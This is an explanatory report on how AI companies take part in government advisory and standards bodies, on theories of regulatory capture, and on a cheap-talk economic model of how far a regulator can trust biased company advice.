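# Industry-government advisory bodies for frontier AI and the risk of capture

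## What are industry-government bodies, and what counts as capture?

Industry-government bodies ("mixed bodies") are committees, boards and other organizations in which regulated companies work with public officials, or people those officials appoint, to advise on, write or enforce rules. Governments use them because companies usually know more about their own products than a regulator does. Regulators overseeing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also depend on the knowledge of the few companies that build them. The main worry about mixed bodies is capture, in which the industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

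A company can help write its own rules without any formal body. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drafted a federal bill on frontier AI safety and took it to members of Congress. Politico obtained the confidential draft and described it on October 16, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess the companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.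 The bill would also override some state AI laws.

Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its contents sensible policies that it had been advocating since June. Many safety advocates disagreed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that within days the company said it would revise the text. This is lobbying, and Congress can adopt or reject the draft. In a mixed body, by contrast, the government itself gives companies a place in the process.

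### Kinds of mixed body

Mixed bodies differ most in what they can decide. Advisory committees only make recommendations, and a government agency decides. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for Congress, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) counted 1,021 committees in fiscal year 2023 under the act, which governs most federal advisory committees. Other bodies draft rules, as in a negotiated rulemaking, where an agency and the affected interests bargain over the text before the agency formally proposes it. The agency still makes the final decision, but it starts from a text that the companies helped to shape.

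A few bodies write binding rules. The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board, for example, writes the rules for US dealers in municipal bonds and leaves enforcement to others. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, paid for by its members, that usually both writes rules for them and disciplines those who break them, usually under a government supervisor. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

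The more power a body holds, the harder its mistakes are to catch. An agency can read an advisory body's slanted recommendation and reject it, but the supervisor of a self-regulatory organization may never hear about a case the organization chose not to bring. An advisory body with little formal power can still have a lot of influence, though, because an agency without the staff to check its work may adopt whatever it recommends.

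### How a US agency makes a rule

Congress usually passes a statute that gives an agency a task and leaves the agency to write the detailed rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Agency staff draft a proposal, often in contact with the firms it will affect, and publish it. Anyone may submit written comments, which the agency must consider before it publishes a final rule with its reasons. A party that dislikes the rule can ask the agency to reconsider or can sue, in which case a court checks whether the agency stayed within its statute and gave adequate reasons. Many lawyers credit these strict procedures with keeping special interests from taking over agencies. Bagley argues in *The Procedure Fetish* that this belief is overstated and that procedure discourages capture only indirectly. In a shorter essay for the Niskanen Center, he adds that procedure can even worsen the problems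 it is meant to solve.

Advisory committees can give advice at any point in this sequence. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, after finding that committees had multiplied and did not work consistently or openly. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* chapter, covers groups that the president or an agency "established or utilized" to obtain advice, unless every member is a federal employee. Before it meets, a committee must file a charter stating its purpose, duties and expected cost. A federal officer must approve each meeting in advance and attend it, and may adjourn it. The committee lapses after two years unless the government renews it or a statute sets another term. FACA also requires balanced membership, open meetings and open records, and only federal officials may decide whether to act on a committee's recommendations.

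Many groups do not have these duties. The act exempts committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve, and lets the Director of National Intelligence exempt others for national security reasons. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences follow separate rules. Congress can exempt any committee by statute, and has done so for an anti-fraud partnership of health insurers and public agencies. The act's definition includes subcommittees, but the General Services Administration, which administers the act, excludes those that report to a parent committee rather than directly to the government, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain. The agency's rule also excludes groups whose members give advice as individuals.

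The word "utilized" leaves another gap in the act's coverage. The legal guide *Federal Advisory Committee Act* cites *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had not "utilized" an American Bar Association committee in the sense Congress intended, although it regularly consulted the committee about candidates for judgeships. Under the current federal rule, an agency utilizes a group only if the agency actually manages or controls the group. A forum run by AI companies would therefore probably stay outside the act even if it advised an agency for years.

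### Stigler's argument

The modern debate about capture began with the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then shapes it mainly for its own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have linked it with the phrase ever since.

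Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, a resource that no company has. An industry can want four things from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and fixed prices. Cash is the obvious choice but often a poor one, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. A barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which had admitted no new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

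He argues that democracies grant such favors because learning about a policy takes more effort than it is worth to most voters. A policy may cost each voter a few dollars and bring a small industry millions, so few voters will learn about it, let alone organize against it. The industry has good reason to organize for it, and can offer a political party votes and resources in return. A politician who refuses such favors to ten large industries will face a well-funded effort by each of them to replace him.

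Stigler looked for evidence in the weight limits that American states had placed on trucks by the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to them. Limits were looser in states where farms had many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, so that trucks competed less with trains. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler conceded that the results of his second test, on occupational licensing, were "not robust".

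The truck data fit Stigler's theory, but they show only who gained, and he inferred the purpose of the rules from that. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended the theory, later defended a milder version. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of drug-testing rules, which may protect patients on balance but still burden small innovators more than established firms. An advantage for large companies can therefore be a side effect of a rule that serves the public.

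### A definition and a test

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss built their definition to close the gap between gain and purpose. For Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, turns regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward its own interests. This can happen in the law itself or in the way officials apply it. Anyone who alleges capture should then show three things:

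1. a stated account of the public interest, specific enough that evidence or argument could prove it wrong;
2. a shift of policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define, and the two editors do not settle on one measure. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that one workable approach is to take the goals in statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, and ask whether special interests have bent policy away from them. This works for an agency with a clear mandate but helps less with frontier AI, where much of the dispute is about what the statute should say.

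Evidence that an industry had a motive or benefited from a regulation does not meet the third requirement. Almost every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone looking for beneficiaries will find some. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it", meaning the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture but, as Carpenter and Moss observe, it proves only that an interested lawyer expected the commission to come round to the railroads' view. They consider Stigler's airline regulator the American case closest to full proof, but even there they find the evidence of industry action incomplete.

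An outcome can benefit an industry without meeting the test for capture, as a dispute over credit card fees shows. Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees that she said broke California law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main federal regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, that made Citibank's late fees subject only to the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank.

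In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) is unsympathetic to the banks' position but declines to call this proven capture. One can argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee limits makes credit cheaper, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the rule serves the public interest. The regulator may also have simply read the statute that way. A convincing charge of capture would need evidence of what the banks did to obtain the rule and a reason to think it harmed the public.

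By contrast, Anthropic's action is on record, since the company confirmed that it wrote the draft bill. But the draft has not changed any policy, and the two sides disagree about where the public interest lies. The episode is evidence of attempted influence, which is legal and which every interest group practices.

Carpenter and Moss accept that such a demanding test will miss some real capture, because companies seldom document an intention to harm the public. They think it is far more common to find capture where there is none. The strict test is sensible for a scholar, but someone designing a new body can guard against capture without waiting for proof, much as a firm separates the people who approve payments from those who make them.

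### Degrees of capture

Capture also varies in severity. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the harm is so great that the public would be better off abolishing the regulation, or replacing both the policy and the agency. Severity depends on the effect on the public, whatever the regulator's motives. An agency that wanted only to please its industry would still count as weakly captured if its rules did some net good. A finding of weak capture is therefore a reason to repair a mixed body, but not in itself a reason to close it.

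Stigler described industries that acquire rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. One of their examples is preemption, in which federal law replaces state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators declared that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. The critics of Anthropic's draft fear this kind of corrosive capture. A safety rule that only the largest AI developers could afford to follow would raise Stigler's concern.

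### Capture without favors

An industry can get its way without campaign money or the promise of a job. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how it can do so through the volume of information it submits. US law sets no limit on how much a party may submit during a rulemaking, and the agency has to consider all of it. A well-funded industry can therefore send studies, memoranda and technical objections from the first draft to the last appeal. Each submission makes it more expensive to keep up, and public interest groups run short of money and experts and drop out, sometimes halfway through. The agency is left with a lopsided record and litigation threats that come mostly from industry, and it gives way on at least some points.

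Even officials who want to resist are exposed to this pressure. It can arise even when companies are merely being thorough and don't plan to manipulate anyone. That case falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent, although the public may end up with the same rule. Wagner's account draws on pollution and toxics regulation, and the danger is greatest where the questions are technical and hard to turn into a risk that the public can easily grasp, as they are in frontier AI.

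Kwak describes "cultural capture," in which regulators come to share an industry's view of the world for reasons other than evidence or self-interest. He argues that this can happen because people trust those they see as members of their own group, defer to those of higher status, and listen to those in their social circle. In laboratory experiments, participants gave more money to members of their own group even when the groups had been formed at random. In another experiment, players offered more to people whom the researchers had labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz.

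A trivia quiz is very different from a banking rule, and Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. His evidence from real agencies is suggestive. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials were often dealing with people whose careers resembled their own. In 2010 a bank executive introduced himself to a visitor who he thought came from the new consumer protection bureau. The visitor, who worked for the bank's existing federal regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

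Both mechanisms operate inside a mixed body, because the companies supply much of the information and their experts meet the same officials month after month. An official on an AI committee may sit beside a company scientist who knows the models far better, earns several times as much and has become a friend. The official may come to see a rule as the company sees it, even though no one has offered a favor.

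## Which bodies link governments with frontier AI companies, and have they shifted the rules?

Most bodies that bring governments and frontier AI companies together can only give advice or test models. In Europe, companies have also helped draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI and a set of technical standards, both of which have legal weight. The table lists the main bodies, including a US board that closed in 2025.

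| Body | Members | Powers | Openness | Conflict-of-interest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety and Security Board (2024–25) | 22 founding members, 13 of them company heads | Advised the Department of Homeland Security | Published its member list and main report | No bar on company heads |
| US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Mostly technology founders, executives and investors | Advises the president | FACA rules on open meetings and records | Federal ethics law; no bar on company heads |
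| US Super Intelligence Force | Senior federal officials | Coordinates policy; no statutory authority | No duty to meet in public | Federal ethics law |
| US testing center (CAISSI) | Federal staff | Tests models that companies submit voluntarily | Stopped publishing its test reports in 2026 | Federal ethics law |
| EU advisory forum | Companies, civil society, academics, EU agencies and standards bodies | Advises the European Commission and member states | Publishes an annual report | Commercial and non-commercial interests must balance |
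| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 experts | Advises the EU's AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models | Publishes members' declarations of interest | Members must be independent of AI providers |
| EU standards committee (JTC 21) | Experts from national standards bodies, many of them company staff | Drafts standards that companies can use to show compliance | Working drafts mostly closed to outsiders | No bar on company staff |
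| UK AI Security Institute | Civil servants, some of them from AI companies | Tests models by agreement with companies | Publishes some results | Civil service rules |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Summarizes evidence but does not prescribe policy | Publishes an annual report | Members must disclose conflicts |

### US bodies

The Department of Homeland Security created the AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airlines. Thirteen of the 22 founding members ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The other nine came from government, a university, civil rights groups and research organizations. In November 2024 the department published a framework, written with the board, that set out voluntary safety duties for AI developers,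 cloud companies and infrastructure owners. Two months later the new Trump administration revoked the executive order behind the board and dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees.

The board therefore left no binding rule that its members could have shaped in their favor. Its membership does show how far a government will go in filling a safety body with the companies whose products it is worried about.

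The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology covers all of science policy. In March 2026 President Trump named 13 members, most of whom lead, founded or invest in technology companies. They included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen. Michael Kratsios, a co-chair, directs the White House science office and used to work for Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

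The council now has a direct role in AI safety because of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced in the fall of 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, defense undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen's venture capital firm. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

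The force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day window that runs to about mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science council (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The council is to examine cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and how well developers control their models and take responsibility for them. New legislation and regulation did not come up at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael's job is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The four leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

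No company executive leads the force, but companies can still influence it. Members of the science council will help assess how well developers control their models, and some of these members run those developers or own large stakes in them. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton is also responsible for carrying out a September 2026 accord with six developers, under which he may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization.

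The government's own technical knowledge of frontier models is mainly in a small Commerce Department center. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the center's parent institute has been filling in.

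Control of the center has moved toward the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior officials of the center would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months before that, the Commerce secretary had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the center. The center also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

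Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered, but outsiders can hardly check while the reports stay private. There is also little public evidence that companies wanted a weaker center, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Losing independence to politicians is a serious problem for a testing body, but it counts as capture only if the industry caused it.

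### Bodies in Europe and at the United Nations

The EU's AI Act of 2024 separates people who represent interests from scientific advisers. An advisory forum of large and small companies, civil society and academics advises the Commission and the board of member-state representatives. The Act requires the forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and gives permanent seats to the EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies and three European standards bodies.

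The scientific panel has a stronger role and a narrower membership, limited to experts who are independent of AI providers. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and can send it a "qualified alert" when they suspect that a model poses a risk across the EU. The office must then decide what to do, but the alert lets outside scientists formally start an inquiry that neither the companies nor the Commission had planned.

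The UK relies on its AI Security Institute, a government body launched in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute has no statutory power to demand access to a model, so it tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies. It has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its budget is larger than the US center's, which makes it less dependent on company expertise, but a company that disliked its work could still withdraw access. A planned UK law on AI has been delayed.

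The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over US opposition. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel summarizes research and does not prescribe policy, so a company would gain much less by influencing it than by influencing a body that drafts rules.

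### Interviews and news reports

Two studies have tried to describe industry influence over AI policy as a whole. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts in the EU and UK. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

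Agenda-setting, or influence over which questions officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy such as private meetings and dinners came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and control of information in nine. Experts in seven interviews pointed to the status of technology executives and engineers, which is one route to what Kwak calls cultural capture. The flood of submissions that concerned Wagner came up in only one interview, perhaps because US agencies had barely started writing rules for general-purpose AI.

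The interviews show how agenda-setting can work. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than officials do. Another expert said the strongest channel of influence was a perceived industry consensus, because governments often defer to one. Both would matter inside an advisory committee. If its members are mostly company engineers, they may spend their time on how to run a test and never ask whether a company that fails it should be allowed to release the model.

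One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had left for Microsoft. Microsoft then became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings between senators, companies and other groups. A personal connection could help a company get a seat in this way, though the interviewee's account does not establish that the aide arranged it.

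Despite these concerns, most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about Stigler's barriers to entry, which only three discussed. None said companies were then seeking capture through the structure of regulatory institutions. However, the interviews took place before Homeland Security announced its board and more than two years before the Super Intelligence Force.

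Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, they do not require proof of intent. Even this easier test was hard to apply, because the interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. The sample was small and not random, and a list of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers. The study is good evidence of what informed people thought in early 2024 about how companies exerted influence, but it cannot show which policies would have been different without that influence.

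For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hype, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 at random from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between late 2023 and early 2025. To choose these, the team started with 24,629 search results, kept only those from Reuters, which it considered the most reliable source, filtered them by title and sampled from what remained.

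The team found 249 instances of its mechanisms, and only 11 of the articles contained none. Claims that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15. The team found a revolving door, meaning moves between government and industry, in ten articles: six in the US, three in the UK and one in France. Four of the ten involved officials who still owned a stake in a company while in office.

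These totals depend heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but 3% of the Reuters stories. The coding also relied heavily on judgment. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This made the final list more careful, but another team might still produce a different one.

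A larger difficulty is that many of the mechanisms are not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. "Playing victim" is ordinary public relations, and a company that disregards an existing privacy law has broken a rule without changing it. The taxonomy also counts direct involvement in rulemaking only when a company lacks legal authority to take part, so a seat on an official committee would not qualify. Birhane and colleagues call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but acknowledge that their results do not show whether any mechanism affected a regulatory outcome. Finding that out requires comparing successive drafts of a particular text.

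### The EU expert group of 2018–19

The European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts in 2018 to write ethics guidelines for AI. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, later described the drafting in a newspaper article, *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019). He had helped prepare a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens.

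Metzinger said that industry representatives objected to the term "red lines", and that the group's chair, a former president of Nokia, asked whether they could remove the phrase "non-negotiable". The April 2019 guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead of red lines. Metzinger also complained that industry members far outnumbered the group's four ethicists.

This is the clearest account of industry action inside any of these bodies, because a participant describes who asked for what. But it comes from only one member, who lost the argument. Other members may have opposed the red lines for their own reasons, such as doubting that an ethics document was the place to ban weapons.

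The effect on regulation is also doubtful. The guidelines were not binding, and the AI Act of 2024 later prohibited social scoring. The Act does not include the weapons ban because it excludes military uses, but that may reflect member states' long-standing desire to keep control of defense. Industry members probably weakened the guidelines, but it is much harder to argue that they shifted the law "consistently or repeatedly", as Carpenter and Moss require for capture.

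### The EU Code of Practice

The stakes were higher for the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, because the AI Act leaves most of the detail of its requirements to the code. The Act requires developers to document their models and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. Companies do not have to sign the code, but signing gives them an agreed way to show that they comply with the Act.

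Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired four working groups and wrote the text. Companies, academics, civil society groups and others could comment on the drafts. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticized this in 2025 as privileged access, because other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings where few could speak.

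The Act's wording encouraged this imbalance. The AI Office may invite model providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". There are practical reasons for the difference, since developers know which tests they can run and would have to carry out the measures. But the chairs heard developers' objections about cost and feasibility directly, while they heard from the people who might bear the risks mostly in writing.

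The treatment of discrimination changed most visibly between drafts. The first draft, of November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies would have to assess. The third draft, of March 2025, moved it to a second list of risks for companies to consider. The required list kept four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Birhane and colleagues say that the Commission's process diluted the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. Their source is a 2025 opinion article published before the final text.

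The final code of July 2025 partly reversed the change. It kept the same four risks compulsory, but it also told companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. Each company therefore has considerable room to decide that a risk to rights is not systemic, but it may not ignore the question. The code also required outside evaluation of the most capable models, except when a model was similar to one already shown to be safe or the company could not find a qualified evaluator.

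OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta's refusal is weak evidence against capture, because every developer would presumably have signed a code that suited them all. However, a company may also refuse a mild code because it hopes to get even weaker rules.

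The code fits the test of capture better than most AI cases because the Act states a public interest to compare it with. It promises a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Moving discrimination off the compulsory list shifted the text away from fundamental rights, at least for a time. There is no proof that the developers caused the shift. They had the access and the motive, but Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US government was also pressing the Commission to drop the code. The chairs may also have thought that other EU laws dealt with discrimination better. A record of each workshop, with the reasons for each later change, would do much to show why the text changed.

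### European technical standards

Companies have a more regular role in JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. It drafts the technical standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, companies that follow it can presume they meet the matching part of the Act. The committee therefore turns legal phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into criteria engineers can check.

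In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of the committee and classed 55% as representatives of companies or consultancies and only 9% as civil society. This is a campaign group's count, and some consultants also work for public bodies. Still, the imbalance is unsurprising, because standards work takes years of unpaid meetings, which large companies, unlike most small charities, can treat as part of an employee's job.

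The committee missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the standards. The Commission later cited the missing standards as a reason to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. An amendment to the Act, in force since July 2026, moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The delay in JTC 21 looks suspicious because companies held most of the seats and gained time from it, but showing capture would require evidence of who blocked which draft and why. One expert suggested to Wei and colleagues that some companies could be slowing the work of AI standards bodies on purpose. There are also innocent explanations: the subject was new, the committee works by consensus, and the Commission had set a short deadline. More than forty European companies also openly asked for a two-year pause in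 July 2025, so the industry had another way to seek more time.

The case matters less for frontier AI than for older kinds of system, because the standards cover high-risk uses, while the code governs the most capable models. But it shows that a committee can help an industry by failing to finish its work, which would not be visible from published texts alone.

### The US testing framework

In the US, the closest equivalent to the code is a framework for testing models before their release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to design it "with AI developers", led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. A developer could ask the government whether a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". It could then give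 the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer would help to choose.

The order gives some decisions to the government alone. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests. The tests measure only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a model that was dangerous in biology but weak at hacking would not be covered. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or mandatory permission before release. A company can decline to take part, and the agencies gain no power to block a model that does badly.

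An earlier draft of the order had a much longer review window, according to Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. A shorter window helps companies that want to release models quickly, so the change is consistent with capture. But the order followed months of infighting within the administration over who should control AI policy, and officials who wanted a short review may have won that fight without help from the companies. Trump had also opposed heavy regulation of AI from the start of the term.

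By early July the government was negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models, according to Stan, citing the Financial Times. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details remained confidential. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information. This is effectively negotiated rulemaking, but only the companies and the government take part, and nobody else has a draft to comment on.

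The government did not always do what the companies wanted. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not allow them back until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice. The action against Anthropic suggests that the companies did not fully control the administration, although Anthropic's rivals may not have objected to it.

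The first of Carpenter and Moss's three requirements is already a problem here, because the order lists both innovation and security as its purposes without setting out how to trade one against the other. A shorter review could therefore count as success or failure. The change from the earlier draft is a visible shift, but only the framework itself would show whether the talks moved policy further. No evidence is available of what the companies asked for or what they received in return for their cooperation. The public cannot tell whether the talks produced a sensible testing program or a very weak one.

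## When can a regulator trust advice from the firms it regulates?

An agency that refused to talk to AI companies would avoid secret bargains but write worse rules. Company staff know what their unreleased models can do, which tests the company can run and how long each test takes. Outside experts may learn of a dangerous ability months after the developer does, or never. The small US testing center could not reproduce much of this knowledge by itself.

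Companies can also help rules keep up with the technology. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers added one during negotiations, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A committee of people who work with the models every day could revise a testing method in weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute.

Some companies may want to be regulated. Suppose two developers are considering spending six more weeks on safety tests. If only one does, its rival releases first and takes some of its customers, so both may skip tests they think are worthwhile. A rule requiring both to run the tests would remove that disadvantage. This argument is weaker when the companies have unequal resources, because a rich developer may favor costly tests as one of Stigler's barriers to entry.

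These are good reasons for an agency to listen to companies, but it still has to decide how much of their advice to believe. Economists have studied that problem for more than forty years.

### A model of biased advice

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The message costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot check it, so economists call it "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender will, in effect, reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes in part of the proof, but the theorem stands.

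In a simple example, an agency must decide how strict a testing rule should be, from 0 (no tests) to 1 (the strictest tests anyone has proposed). The strictness that would serve the public best is s. The company knows s because it has studied its models, while the agency knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the agency sets strictness y, the public's loss is (y − s)², so an error twice as large does four times the harm. The company wants a somewhat laxer rule, s − b, and its own loss is (y − (s − b))². The number b measures the conflict of interest and is 0.1 in this example.

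If the agency believed any figure the company reported, the company would understate s by 0.1. If the agency expected this and added 0.1 back, the company would understate s by 0.2. Because the company would offset any such correction, no exact figure can be credible.

A vaguer message can be trusted. Suppose the company says only whether s is below or above a cut-off, c. The agency then sets strictness at the midpoint of the reported range, which is c/2 or (1 + c)/2. The company will answer honestly only if it is indifferent between these two levels when s is exactly c. Its preferred strictness at that point, c − b, must therefore be halfway between them, which gives c = 1/2 + 2b, or 0.7 when b = 0.1. The agency sets strictness at 0.35 if the company says s is below 0.7, and at 0.85 if it says s is above.

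The company has no reason to lie about this. If s is 0.8, it wants a strictness of 0.7. Telling the truth would get it 0.85, while lying would get it 0.35, which is further from what it wants because the company also thinks that dangerous models need a fairly strict rule. If a company wanted no rule whatever the facts, nothing it said would be credible.

The company cannot credibly distinguish more than two ranges. Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, shows that each successive range must be wider than the last by 4b (here 0.4), so three ranges would not fit between 0 and 1.

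Without advice, the agency would set 0.5, and its mean squared error would be 1/12, or 0.083. This advice from the biased company reduces the error to 0.031, a cut of nearly two thirds. This is the best case, since the model also allows an outcome in which the agency ignores the company and the company says nothing useful.

Advice quickly loses value as interests diverge. If b is 0.2, the cut-off rises to 0.9, and the agency will hear "below 0.9" nine times out of ten. The cut-off reaches 1 when b is 0.25, and at that value or above, advice carries no information.

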